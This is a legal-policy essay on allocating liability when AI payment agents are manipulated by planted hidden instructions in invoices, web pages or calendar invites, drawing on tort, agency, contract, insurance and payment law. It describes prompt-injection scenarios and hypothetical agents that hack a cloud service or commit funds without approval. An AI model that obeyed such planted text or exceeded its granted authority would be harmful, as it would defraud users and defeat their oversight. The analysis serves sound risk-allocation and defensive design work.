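James Santelli was killed while staying at a Super 8 motel in Indiana, and his estate sued the owner, Abu Rahmatullah, for failing to protect him. The trial judge let the jury assign part of the fault to the killer. In March 2012 the state's court of appeals adopted section 14, according to Case Clips' *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2012), a digest from the Indiana Office of Court Services. The appeals judges distinguished two people who are careless independently from a person whose carelessness consists of failing to prevent another person's act.

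Indiana's highest court rejected section 14 the following year. Case Clips' *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013) reproduces its reasoning, which rests on the state's Comparative Fault Act. Legislators had amended the Act's definition of fault in 1995 to include intentional acts, so the jury had to consider the killer's fault. The Act had also abolished joint and several liability, which the court saw as a fair exchange for letting slightly careless claimants recover damages. Because the Act allows no contribution, Rahmatullah could not have recovered the killer's share, and the court thought it would be "incongruous" to make him pay it.

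Two of these reasons are weak when the victim is blameless and the criminal cannot be found. A client who was not careless gains nothing from the end of contributory negligence to make up for losing joint liability, and a right of contribution against a missing thief is worth nothing. The argument from the statute's wording is much stronger, and a court in a state with similar wording would probably follow it.

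Utah's court reached the same result by three votes to two. North Eastern Services ran homes for people with disabilities, and one of its employees sexually assaulted a neighbour's child in 2008. An earlier employer in the same field had fired him for sexually abusive conduct. The manager who hired him at North Eastern never asked about his previous job, and the earlier employer had no record of a call about him. The company wanted the jury to assign part of the fault to the employee, which would reduce what it owed the child's family.

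The majority allowed this because Utah's statute defines fault to include "any actionable breach of legal duty, act, or omission" that contributes to an injury, and an assault is an act. It conceded that its reading might weaken a company's incentive to prevent deliberate wrongs, but thought it would be odd to exclude those wrongs when the statute already required juries to assign fault for gross negligence and recklessness. The dissenters replied that the legislature had wanted to help careless claimants, who had never needed that help in suits over deliberate harm. They feared that duties to guard against crime would become unenforceable.

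Courts in Florida, Kansas and Tennessee, by contrast, have refused to let careless defendants reduce what they owe by blaming a deliberate wrong that they should have guarded against. Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota count the deliberate wrongdoer's share of fault, as Indiana does. Bublick found in 2003 that most courts that had decided the question did not compare deliberate wrongs with carelessness, but she described an "emerging minority" that did.

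Bublick argues that assigning a share of fault to the criminal may in effect undo a duty that courts have only just recognised. Her main example is the murder of Teena Brandon in Nebraska. Brandon reported a rape to the county sheriff, who did not arrest the two men responsible, and they killed Brandon within the week. The Nebraska Supreme Court held that the county had owed Brandon protection, but the trial judge then assigned 85% of the $80,000 in non-economic damages to the murderers and entered judgment against the county for $17,360.97. The Supreme Court reversed that division in 2001 because Nebraska's statute did not allow it.

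A developer in Indiana could benefit in the same way. It might lose on duty, foreseeability and reasonable care, yet pay only a fraction of the loss because the thief it should have guarded against was much more at fault.

### How juries have divided the blame

Utah's majority had a practical answer, which was that jurors can give a careless defendant a large share. Its opinion lists some real divisions:

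| Case | Careless defendant | Share of the careless defendant | Share of the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Paragon v. Bartolini* (Indiana, 2003) | A bar that failed to keep out an attacker or stop a beating in its car park | 80% | 20% |
| *Hutcherson v. City of Phoenix* (Arizona, 1998) | An emergency operator who gave a call too low a priority before a murder | 75% | 25% |
| *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (California, 1991) | A bar that failed to protect a customer | 20% | 75% |

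These cases show that defendants do not always escape with a small share of the damages. They also suggest that a victim's compensation can depend heavily on the jury, because the two bars received very different shares for broadly similar failings. Under several liability, the escrow client could collect $400,000 if the jury gave the thief 20% of the fault, but only $75,000 if it gave the thief 85%, as the Nebraska judge did with the murderers.

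Section 14 makes the result more predictable, and its reasoning suits planted instructions well. A payment agent needs safeguards against hidden text because thieves will plant it, so a company that leaves them out has failed to protect people from that specific risk. The section would not apply if the company's only failing was software that misread genuine invoices. It also belongs to a volume about injury and damage to tangible property, so a court would have to extend it to stolen money. Few claims over hijacked agents are likely to involve injury, so whether courts extend the section may matter more than whether they follow Indiana's approach or Florida's.

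### What each party controls

A jury still needs a basis for dividing the fault between the developer and the firm. IMDA's discussion paper starts with control, meaning what each party was able to change, and then moves to what a reasonable party in that position would have done.

The group applied this method to a hypothetical user, Alice, whose personal assistant agent hacks a cloud company to book her a place in a popular class. No outsider manipulates the agent in this example, but the areas of control are much the same when one does. The table below summarises the group's account of these areas and applies it to the escrow theft.

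| Party | What it controls | What the law could ask of it in the escrow case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests and limits on the model's output | Train the model to resist planted text, and disclose how often attacks still succeed |
| Tool provider | The tool's functions, access controls and rate limits | Offer credentials restricted to approved accounts |
| Developer | The agent's design, its choice of tools, and its features for approval and monitoring | Test the agent with hidden instructions, and build in a hold on unusual payments |
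| Deployer | The task, the agent's permissions, and the procedures for human oversight | Withhold the power to pay new accounts, and check the agent's work periodically |
| User | The request, and any approval the system asks for | Follow the firm's payment policy, and read a payment before approving it |
| Victim | Almost nothing | Nothing, unless it supplied wrong information |

On this view, the model developer's share should usually be small, because it has little say in how customers use its model. Some members of the group disagreed, because developers have the most control over a model's basic behaviour. Their argument is stronger if a developer concealed poor test results, since the companies further down the chain could not have known they needed stronger limits.

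The group found Alice's case harder. She had told her agent to ask before doing anything sensitive, but it didn't. The group suggested judging the user of an agent sold to the general public as a "reasonable non-technical user", who might be expected to give sensible instructions and respond to clear warnings. Expecting constant supervision would defeat the purpose of the product, and even constant supervision would not reveal white text on a white page. The homeowner whose agent obeyed a malicious calendar invitation should therefore carry little or no fault.

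The escrow firm's employee is in a different position, because people who handle payments for a living know about forged invoices. The group accepts that the standard can vary with the user. But the employee's carelessness would seldom reduce what the client recovers, because an employer is liable for mistakes its staff make at work, so the employee's share of the loss would be added to the firm's.

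In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would rely mainly on the interaction log as evidence of control. This is a timestamped record of what the agent read, planned and did, and which approvals it sought. It could show the jury whether the developer's software ever offered to hold the payment, or whether the firm had switched that feature off. If the log is missing or selective, Yao would let the court draw an inference against the company that controlled the logging. That seems fair, because otherwise a company could reduce its share of the loss by recording as little as possible.

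### A deceived agent and a deceived employee

If a human clerk had carelessly paid the thief's invoice, the client would not have to show that the firm's managers had done anything wrong. An employer is liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, a rule known as *respondeat superior*. The firm would be liable even though the thief deceived the clerk, because a clerk who pays a false bill is still trying to do the job. An employer avoids this liability mainly when an employee goes off on private business, which lawyers call a frolic.

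*Respondeat superior* makes an employer liable for somebody else's tort. Software cannot commit a tort, so the client will have difficulty extending the rule to software that has taken over the clerk's work. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, add that legal agency requires both sides to agree to the relationship, which a language model cannot do.

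Employers direct how their staff work and are usually liable for the harm their staff cause, while a customer who hires an independent contractor specifies only the result and is generally not liable for the contractor's carelessness. Kolt (2025) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that applying this distinction naively would reward businesses for supervising their agents less, since a loosely controlled agent would look more like a contractor.

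Yao nevertheless finds the comparison with contractors useful for a person who sets a goal and leaves the method to the agent. He discusses a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would look to whoever built or deployed an agent that could promise so much money without a spending cap or a request for confirmation, and would not automatically hold the user to a commitment he had never seen.

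That is a sensible way to treat an individual who buys a finished product, but it should not excuse the escrow firm, which deployed the agent and chose its permissions. The contractor rule is tolerable partly because the victim can sue the contractor instead, and no one can sue the agent.

Kolt uses agency law as a source of principles and does not propose applying it to AI directly. The Restatement (Third) of Agency makes a principal, the person for whom an agent acts, liable for harm caused by the principal's own negligence in choosing, training or supervising the agent. Under a comparable test, an escrow firm would be negligent if it bought a payment agent without asking how the agent handled hidden instructions, or gave the agent access to the bank and never checked its work. To divide liability among companies, Kolt suggests considering which could have prevented the harm and which has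 the resources to compensate for it.

These principles help to describe what a careful deployer does, but they add little to the client's existing negligence claim. They also leave the client without a negligence claim when somebody fools a careful firm's agent, even though the client could recover from the same firm if a careless clerk had fallen for the same trick. A court could close this gap by treating the agent's conduct as the firm's own and asking whether a clerk who acted that way would have been careless. IMDA's working group looked briefly at agency law before turning to contract and negligence, and American courts have not yet had to choose between these approaches. Until one does, a claim under the client's contract with the firm is safer.

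### How contracts move the loss

The companies have usually agreed in advance who bears which risks, and the supplier normally writes the agreement. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, customers decide what access and authority to give an agent and are "responsible for actions [agents] take". Customers must also provide oversight suited to the task, monitor their accounts and report errors promptly to the bank or payment provider.

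The payments clause makes the customer responsible for "transactions made on your behalf", with no exception for transactions an outsider triggered. A customer could argue that a payment to a thief was not made on its behalf. OpenAI could reply that the agent used authority the customer had given it, and the clause about actions and access supports that argument.

Anthropic's consumer terms similarly make customers "responsible for all activity under the account". ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes a further warning from the May 2026 version: "Actions may not be error free or operate as you intended."

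Suppliers to businesses also limit how much they can owe. According to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap*, Anthropic's commercial terms cap each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. ConductAtlas reports the provision at 285 of the 352 platforms it tracks.

Suppose the escrow firm pays its developer $24,000 a year under a contract with the same kind of cap. The firm repays its client $500,000 and asks the developer to share the cost. Even if the agent was badly designed, the developer owes at most $24,000, and the firm bears the other $476,000. The developer may also argue that the firm's payment to its client was an indirect loss. If that argument succeeds, the developer owes nothing. If the developer buys its model on similar terms, it can recover little from the model developer.

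An indemnity, a promise to cover somebody else's liability, can shift a loss from the deployer back to the developer, but the usual ones do not cover losses from a manipulated agent. OpenAI indemnifies its business customers against claims that its models' output infringes intellectual property, but not against the theft of money. That indemnity lapses if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features, and OpenAI gives none for beta services, which may include the newest agent features.

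None of these terms binds the escrow client. A contract generally binds only the people who made it, a rule called privity, so the cap between the developer and the firm does not limit what the client can claim from the developer in tort. If section 14 applied, the client could still seek $425,000. But the licence may require the firm to indemnify the developer against claims from third parties. The developer would then pay the client and claim the money from the firm. If the firm could not pay, the developer would bear the loss.

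IMDA's working group worried that if every company in the chain disclaims responsibility, the risk ends up with whoever has the least bargaining power. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act limits such disclaimers, and many American courts refuse to enforce a clause that excuses gross negligence. The group also thought that a developer should not exaggerate an agent's reliability and then rely on a broad disclaimer. The escrow firm is a business, so legal limits on disclaimers would protect it less than they would protect Alice. Its best chance to change the result is before it signs, when it can ask for a higher liability cap for losses from planted instructions or a warranty that specific safeguards are in place.

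### Insurance

A firm that can't pass the loss to its developer may try to claim on its insurance, but insurers have become warier of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. They apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation. The exclusions could therefore affect the developer whose agent flooded a house more than the firm that lost its client's money.

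The escrow firm would look first to its professional liability, cyber and crime policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted what it calls an absolute exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability cover, and the wording is broad enough to apply to almost any use of AI. A firm with that clause in its policy could lose its cover for payment errors as soon as it let an agent handle payments.

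Crime policies often cover computer fraud, but courts have disagreed about thefts in which an employee was tricked into sending the money. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), a federal appeals court made an insurer cover a transfer of about $4.8 million that staff made after receiving forged emails. Another appeals court had ruled for the insurer in *Apache v. Great American* (2016), because the fraudulent email was only one step in a scheme that ended with employees paying a supplier's genuine invoices into the thieves' account. The escrow firm's argument is stronger than Apache's in one way, since no employee approved the payment. The insurer would answer that the firm's own authorised software sent the money.

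New policies address AI more directly. Since 2024, the cyber insurer Coalition has offered policy wording that includes security failures caused by AI. Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, sells cover for AI systems that perform worse than expected, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for agents with a security standard and audits. A buyer should check whether such a policy covers an agent that works as designed but follows an attacker's instructions, and whether it reimburses money stolen from a customer as well as the cost of investigating the attack. Insurers often set a much lower limit for payment fraud than for the rest of a policy.

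The client's recovery may also depend on the developer's insurance. A small software company may be unable to pay $425,000, or even $125,000, from its own funds, so an AI exclusion in its policy could cost the client more than a jury's decision to blame the thief.

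## How payment law already allocates losses from deception

The escrow firm can also seek to recover its loss from its bank. Software suppliers largely set their own liability by contract, but an American bank can't contract out of its duty to refund unauthorised transfers. Payment law has covered losses from deception for decades, in much more detail than tort law covers AI agents.

Most payment rules distinguish unauthorised payments from payments that a thief tricked the account holder into making. The bank often has to refund the first kind but usually doesn't have to refund the second. A payment by a manipulated agent doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the firm gave the agent power to pay bills and the thief deceived only the software.

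### When a thief empties a business account

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, covers wire transfers and similar payments by businesses. It allocates the loss in stages:

1. The customer bears the loss if it authorised the payment order, or if someone whose acts bind it under agency law did so.
2. Otherwise the bank must refund the payment, unless it had agreed with the customer on a commercially reasonable security procedure for verifying orders.
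3. If there was such a procedure, and the bank proves that it followed it and acted in good faith, the customer bears the loss even though it never authorised the payment.
4. The loss returns to the bank if the customer proves that the thief did not work through the customer's staff, its systems or information from a source it controlled.

A judge, not a jury, decides whether a procedure was commercially reasonable. The judge considers the customer's wishes, the usual size and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use.

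The bank lost on this point in the First Circuit's *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012). Over seven days in May 2009, thieves made six withdrawals from a Maine building company's account by answering its security questions correctly. Mondaq's *Customers Recover Losses in Bank Security Breaches* puts the total at $588,851.26. The bank's software flagged every withdrawal as high-risk, but nobody at the bank reviewed the warnings or called Patco. The bank recovered some of the money, but the company still lost more than $345,000.

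The bank's authentication technology fully complied with federal guidance, according to Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012), but the court objected to how the bank used it. The bank asked security questions for every payment above $1, so Patco's staff typed the answers constantly, which gave keystroke-recording malware many chances to capture them. The court sent the case back to the trial judge to consider what obligations Patco itself had.

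Two years later another federal appeals court ruled for the bank in *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014). In March 2010 thieves used malware to obtain the login of an employee at Choice Escrow, a Missouri escrow company, and sent $440,000 to an account in Cyprus. BancorpSouth had offered "dual control", which requires one employee to enter a payment and a second to approve it with a separate login. Choice Escrow had declined in writing, partly because one of its two authorised employees was often out of the office. Under Article 4A, a customer that turns down a reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to use a weaker one bears the risk of that choice.

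The two banks used broadly similar technology. Patco's bank ignored warnings, whereas BancorpSouth had offered a precaution that would probably have stopped the theft.

In the hypothetical case, the bank would probably win even if a court found that the firm had not authorised the $500,000 payment. The bank received the signals it had agreed to trust, as in *Fraser v. Mint Mobile*, and the thief reached the agent through the firm's own inbox. The firm's best chance would be to show that the bank's software had flagged a large payment to a new account and that nobody had checked it. The client could not make this claim, because Article 4A gives the refund to the bank's customer, which is the firm.

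Dual control would help only if the firm kept its two approvers independent. To save time, a firm that had accepted dual control might give one agent both logins, or have one agent enter payments and another approve them after reading the same invoice. A single planted instruction could then get past both checks, and the bank could still prove that it had followed the agreed procedure.

### When a thief deceives two businesses

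Sometimes the dispute is between the payer and the intended recipient. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), one car dealer agreed to buy 20 Ford Explorers from another for about $736,000. A hacker broke into the email account of the seller's manager and sent the buyer instructions to wire the money to a Texas account. The buyer paid the hacker and collected the cars, and the seller sued for the price.

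The trial judge ruled for the seller because it had never received the buyer's payment. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed. It borrowed a principle from the law on forged cheques and impostors, under which the loss falls on whichever party was better placed to prevent the fraud by taking reasonable care. If both were careless, the court would divide the loss between them. The trial court would have to determine how well the seller had protected its email and whether the buyer should have telephoned to confirm the new instructions.

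The same dispute could arise if a thief broke into a supplier's email and sent the escrow firm an invoice with hidden text. The supplier would want its money, and the firm would say it had already paid. Under the *Beau Townsend* approach, a court would compare the supplier's email security with the firm's decision to let an agent change payment details without a phone call. The court would not assign the thief a share of the fault, although it would in an Indiana tort case. But the opinion is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts, and it concerns two companies with a contract between them.

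American law imposes a lighter duty on the bank that receives stolen money. Under Article 4A, that bank can generally credit the account number on a payment order even if the name doesn't match, unless it actually knows of the mismatch. In *Studco v. 1st Advantage* (2025), a federal appeals court applied that rule to reverse a judgment against a credit union that had received more than $550,000 from a deceived manufacturer.

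### When the account belongs to a consumer

Consumers have stronger protection than businesses. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, limits what a consumer can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers. A customer who reports a stolen card or access code within two business days of discovering the theft owes at most $50. After that the limit rises to $500. A customer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it can lose everything the thief takes after the deadline. Carelessness, even writing the PIN on the card, doesn't raise these limits.

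Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. This covers a thief who poses as the bank, persuades a customer to reveal a passcode and then sends the money. If the thief uses the same lie to persuade the customer to send the money, the customer has authorised the transfer and Regulation E gives no refund.

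The regulation also excludes transfers by a person the consumer "furnished" with access, until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. If the homeowner from the product liability example lets an agent pay household bills, and planted text makes it pay a thief, a court could classify that payment in three ways.

| Who made the payment | Who bears the loss under Regulation E |
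|---|---|
| The homeowner, using the agent as a tool | The homeowner, who authorised it |
| The agent's supplier, using access that the homeowner had furnished | The homeowner, unless they had already told the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments |
| The thief, using the agent as a tool | Mostly the bank, if the homeowner reports the theft promptly |

The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) takes a position close to the one in the second row and regards it as largely settled. It says users who hand credentials to a third party, "human or AI", are responsible for what follows, unless they had notified the bank or the bank broke its own security procedures. Goodwin thinks the main uncertainty is in disputes between users and the platforms that initiate payments for them.

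That rule makes sense for an agent that books the wrong flight, because the user chose the agent and the bank couldn't have known about the mistake. It is less convincing when a stranger chose the payee and the amount. The homeowner gave access to the agent, not to the thief, and Regulation E's official commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the consumer's access by fraud. The third row therefore best describes a hijacked payment. A bank would argue that this thief never obtained the access code and only influenced software that the homeowner chose to trust. No court appears to have decided the point.

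IMDA's paper describes the same difficulty more generally. When an agent follows its instructions, the law can "look through" it to the person who gave them, but when the agent departs from those instructions, there may be no human intention behind the act. On payments, the paper refers readers to Nydia Remolina's *Agentic Payments: When is a payment (un)authorised?* (2026).

IMDA also discusses *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which Singapore's highest court upheld cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market rate because of a glitch. The majority looked at what the programmer of the winning party's software knew when writing it, and found the programmer hadn't known of the mistake. The case would not help a thief who planted an instruction, because the thief knew that nobody meant to make the payment. But a bank that carried out the payment honestly could cite the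 case to argue that customers are bound by what their software does. IMDA doubts that the reasoning transfers easily to AI agents, since an agent may make choices that no programmer considered.

### What the card networks promise

A separate federal rule caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, and the main networks usually waive even that. But the rule treats a purchase as authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. A merchant could argue that an AI agent with working card credentials had apparent authority.

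The networks are trying to settle the question with better evidence of what the user allowed. tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) describes systems in which the agent never holds the card number. Each purchase carries a signed record of the user's permission, called a mandate, which can limit the amount, the merchants and the period. These systems are new. In April 2026, Visa launched a service to connect agent platforms to its network, and Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes it as a pilot with a handful of partners.

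A mandate is a useful safeguard because a payment system can reject a purchase above the limit, but it is weaker as proof that the user wanted a particular purchase. Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $150 on running shoes, and hidden text on a fraudulent shop's page causes the agent to buy there. Hogan Lovells points out that an instruction resulting from prompt injection can be technically valid and within the agent's permitted scope. The shop could produce the signed mandate as evidence that the user had agreed to the purchase.

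American Express has gone furthest, according to the personal blog tianpan.co, by committing to cover erroneous purchases by agents that it has registered and verified. That promise would be valuable if "erroneous" includes purchases that an outsider caused, but a cardholder would need to check the network's actual terms. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) reports that participants at a June 2026 meeting of payment specialists noted that four major technical standards for agents' payments had emerged within a year. The law has no recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an agent.

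### Britain makes both banks pay

Since 7 October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most people who fall for authorised push payment scams, in which a thief deceives someone into sending money. The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it each bear half of the reimbursement. The sending firm must normally repay the victim within five business days.

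The scheme covers individuals, charities and very small businesses, for payments between British accounts, up to £85,000 per claim. Firms may deduct an excess of up to £100 and can refuse people who did not take enough care, but they can do neither if a vulnerability affected the victim's ability to protect themselves. The scheme excludes international payments, transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges and ordinary disputes with sellers. More than 99% of reimbursable claims fall within the cap, though the escrow client's $500,000 would far exceed it.

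This scheme assumes that the thief deceived a person, so it may not cover a payment made by a hijacked agent. If the user didn't know about the payment, it would look unauthorised, and the payment firm is generally liable for unauthorised payments under existing British rules, according to Pinsent Masons. But if the user's standing permission to the agent counts as authorisation, the user might qualify under neither rule. A bank would then have to reimburse someone deceived by a false invoice but not someone whose agent was manipulated with the same invoice, which is hard to justify.

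Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might extend the reimbursement model to AI agents by analogy. In July 2026 the British government consulted on whether its rules on consent and liability for unauthorised payments need to change for agents, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which created the reimbursement scheme, also planned a formal consultation on it for December 2026.

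### Did liability make the banks more careful?

The British scheme offers a rare chance to see how firms respond when the law makes them pay for losses from a thief's deception. The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which compares the scheme's first year with the months before the regulator settled its final rules.

| Measure | April to December 2023 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
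|---|---|---|
| Share of scam losses reimbursed | 54% | 65% |
| Scam payments per month | About 39,600 | About 34,700 |
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |

After adjusting for the season, the evaluators found that the value of scams had fallen by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Their reimbursement rate of 65% includes losses that the scheme doesn't cover, such as many payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. The PSR (2026) counts only claims within the scheme and reports a rate of 88%, or £316 million, for the 18 months to March 2026. Reimbursement rates still ranged from 21% to 94% across banks, although some of that variation reflects how firms kept their records.

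The firms whose liability had changed most made the largest changes to their controls. Many large banks had already reimbursed victims under a voluntary code, and they mainly described refining existing controls. Firms outside the code more often described new investment. One told the evaluators that its new exposure had prompted a review led by its chief executive, and that the scheme was "the main driver behind the investment". The firm added machine-learning models, closer monitoring of incoming money and the ability to hold risky payments. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

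The results for receiving firms are especially informative because these firms generally paid victims nothing before the scheme. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut them by at most 23%, and some made no cut at all. The regulator had also begun publishing each firm's fraud and reimbursement figures in October 2023, but the evaluators found little evidence that publishing them changed firms' precautions. Firms mostly used the figures to compare themselves with competitors.

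Other causes could explain part of the improvement. The scheme applied to every firm at once, so the evaluators had no unaffected group for comparison. The firms with the worst records also had the most room to improve, and unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average on their own. Some firms were responding to wider regulatory scrutiny or trying to keep customers' trust. In October 2023 and again in October 2024, Britain also extended its system for checking that an account's name matches its number, although that system already covered about 90% of transactions.

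Victims of investment scams can also take 18 months to report them, so many scams from the scheme's first year were still missing when the evaluators collected their figures. Some thieves may have switched to international payments, which the scheme doesn't cover. Losses on those payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025.

Payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the scheme caused the whole rise in international scams, and scams that victims had not yet reported fell as much as the others, the net effect is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. The evaluators think fraud would otherwise have grown, so the true benefit may be larger. There is fairly strong evidence that liability led firms to take more precautions, but weaker evidence on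 how much fraud those precautions prevented.

The scheme does not seem to have made victims careless. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution, though some found that exception hard to use. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the scheme existed, so it had little chance to change their behaviour.

Some people the evaluators consulted objected that the scheme puts the cost on payment firms, although many scams begin on online platforms and phone networks. A version for hijacked agents would likewise give banks a reason to hold suspicious payments, but it would not directly reward developers for preventing planted text from triggering payments. Freshfields suggests that payment firms consider sharing the risk with agents' developers by contract, though the developers would have to agree.

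## Which liability rule leads to safer design

British payment firms changed their precautions once they had to cover scam losses. Developers and deployers of AI agents may respond the same way, so the liability rule could affect how many thefts happen as well as who pays for them.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. It should therefore often place a loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party able to prevent it at the lowest cost. This isn't always the party with the cheapest precaution. In the escrow example, the firm's payment cap costs $300 and the developer's separation of instructions from data costs $2,000, but separation prevents more theft. Separation cuts the yearly cost of thefts and precautions from $10,000 to $3,000 per deployer, while the cap alone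 cuts it only to $5,300, so if only one company could act, it should be the developer.

In fact both can act, which would bring the total down to $2,800. The economist Steven Shavell analysed accidents that two parties can each help prevent, and he distinguished how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan illustrates the difference with a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury find that choice negligent. For an AI agent, care includes separation and payment caps. The level of activity is how many agents the developer sells and how many payments a firm lets its agent make.

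### Five rules applied to the escrow theft

Suppose each company knows these figures, considers only its own costs, can pay whatever it owes, and makes no side agreement with the other.

If only the attacker is liable, the client bears nearly every loss. Neither company saves anything by taking precautions, so neither does.

If the firm alone must repay clients, whether or not it was careless, it spends $300 on a cap that saves it $5,000. The developer owes nothing, so it leaves its agent as it is. A firm is in roughly this position when its contract requires it to repay its client and it can recover almost nothing from its supplier.

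If the developer alone is strictly liable, it spends $2,000 on separation to avoid $9,000 in expected losses. The firm has no reason to buy a cap, because the cap would save money only for the developer.

Under negligence, each company can avoid liability by taking its own precaution. If the firm has a cap and the developer hasn't separated instructions from data, the developer expects to pay $5,000 a year in damages, so it prefers to spend $2,000 on separating them. If the developer has separated them, a firm without a cap expects to pay up to $1,000, so it prefers to spend $300 on a cap. Both companies therefore take precautions, and clients bear the few remaining losses because neither company was careless.

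A fifth rule makes the developer strictly liable, except that a firm at fault pays its own share of the loss. The developer still has good reason to separate. A firm without a cap would owe part of an expected loss of $1,000 a year, so it buys the cap if it expects a court to assign it more than 30% of the loss.

| Who is liable | Developer separates? | Firm caps payments? | Yearly cost per deployer | Who bears the remaining thefts |
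|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the attacker | No | No | $10,000 | Client |
| The firm alone | No | Yes | $5,300 | Firm |
| The developer alone, strictly | Yes | No | $3,000 | Developer |
| Each company, if careless | Yes | Yes | $2,800 | Client |
| The developer strictly, less the firm's share of fault | Yes | Yes | $2,800 | Developer |

Negligence and the fifth rule lead to the same precautions, but negligence leads to more use of agents. Suppose a small firm would save $2,500 a year in labour by using an agent, and would pay $2,300 for both safeguards, one of them through its licence fee. Under negligence, the firm uses the agent because it saves more than it spends. But the remaining thefts cost its clients another $500, so the agent costs $300 more than it saves overall. Under the fifth rule, the developer would add that $500 to its fee, and the firm would keep paying a clerk instead.

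The result for negligence also depends on how fault is divided. In a state like Indiana, which assigns part of the fault to the thief and makes each defendant pay only its own share, a jury might put 70% on the thief and 30% on a developer that had left out separation. That developer would expect to pay $1,500 a year instead of $5,000. Because separation costs $2,000, the developer would leave its agent unprotected, and the yearly cost would rise to $5,300. Separation would be worthwhile for the developer only if it expected to bear at least 40% of the fault. Indiana's approach could therefore remove the incentive for safer design even if every court correctly decided what reasonable care required.

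### Could the companies correct a bad rule themselves?

The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that people who can bargain easily may reach an efficient result whichever of them the law makes liable. If the escrow firm is liable and already has a cap, separation would save it another $4,500 a year, so it should be willing to pay the developer between $2,000 and $4,500 to build it. If the developer is liable, it could offer a discount to firms that cap payments, or supply the agent with a cap already switched on.

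Such a bargain is unlikely if only the attacker is liable, because neither company bears the loss. Weil (2025) observes in *The Case for AI Liability* that dissatisfied users can switch to a competitor, while an injured third party has no such influence. The escrow client could choose a different firm, but it can't compare agents it has never heard of.

Bargaining also breaks down when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose only one in three developers that advertise separation has built it properly. A firm that can't tell them apart should pay no more than $1,500 for a feature that would be worth $4,500 if genuine. An honest developer couldn't recover its $2,000 cost, so it might stop offering the feature. George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 in the market for used cars.

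A developer could show its confidence by promising to cover any theft, but contracts usually do the opposite. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, suppliers sell software "as is" and disclaim liability in terms that customers can't negotiate. If the contract limits the developer's liability to $24,000, as in the earlier example, the developer expects to reimburse the firm $480 a year without separation. Separation would reduce that to $48, so the developer would spend $2,000 to save $432.

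Insolvency has a similar effect, even when the victim isn't bound by the contract. Ramakrishnan thinks the possibility of insolvency favours a negligence rule. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to prefer the smaller one. Under negligence, extra precautions might persuade a jury that the developer wasn't at fault.

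The argument is sound, but it makes little difference in the escrow example. Suppose the firm has a cap and the developer has only $110,000 available to pay a claim. Under strict liability, separation would reduce the developer's expected payments from $2,200 a year to $220, a saving of $1,980, which is slightly less than separation costs. Under negligence, separation would save the full $2,200, so the developer would adopt it. The two rules lead to different choices only if the developer has between $100,000 and about $111,000. A developer with less wouldn't adopt separation under either rule, and one with more would adopt it under both. Negligence would have a larger advantage if the safeguard stopped only half of all attacks, because a strictly liable developer would still pay for the other half.

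Compulsory insurance is a more direct remedy. Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's proposal to require more insurance from developers whose models could do more damage. Escrow firms would benefit if the suppliers of their AI agents had to carry insurance, since a thief who finds a message that manipulates one agent can use it against every firm that runs the same agent.

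### The case for negligence

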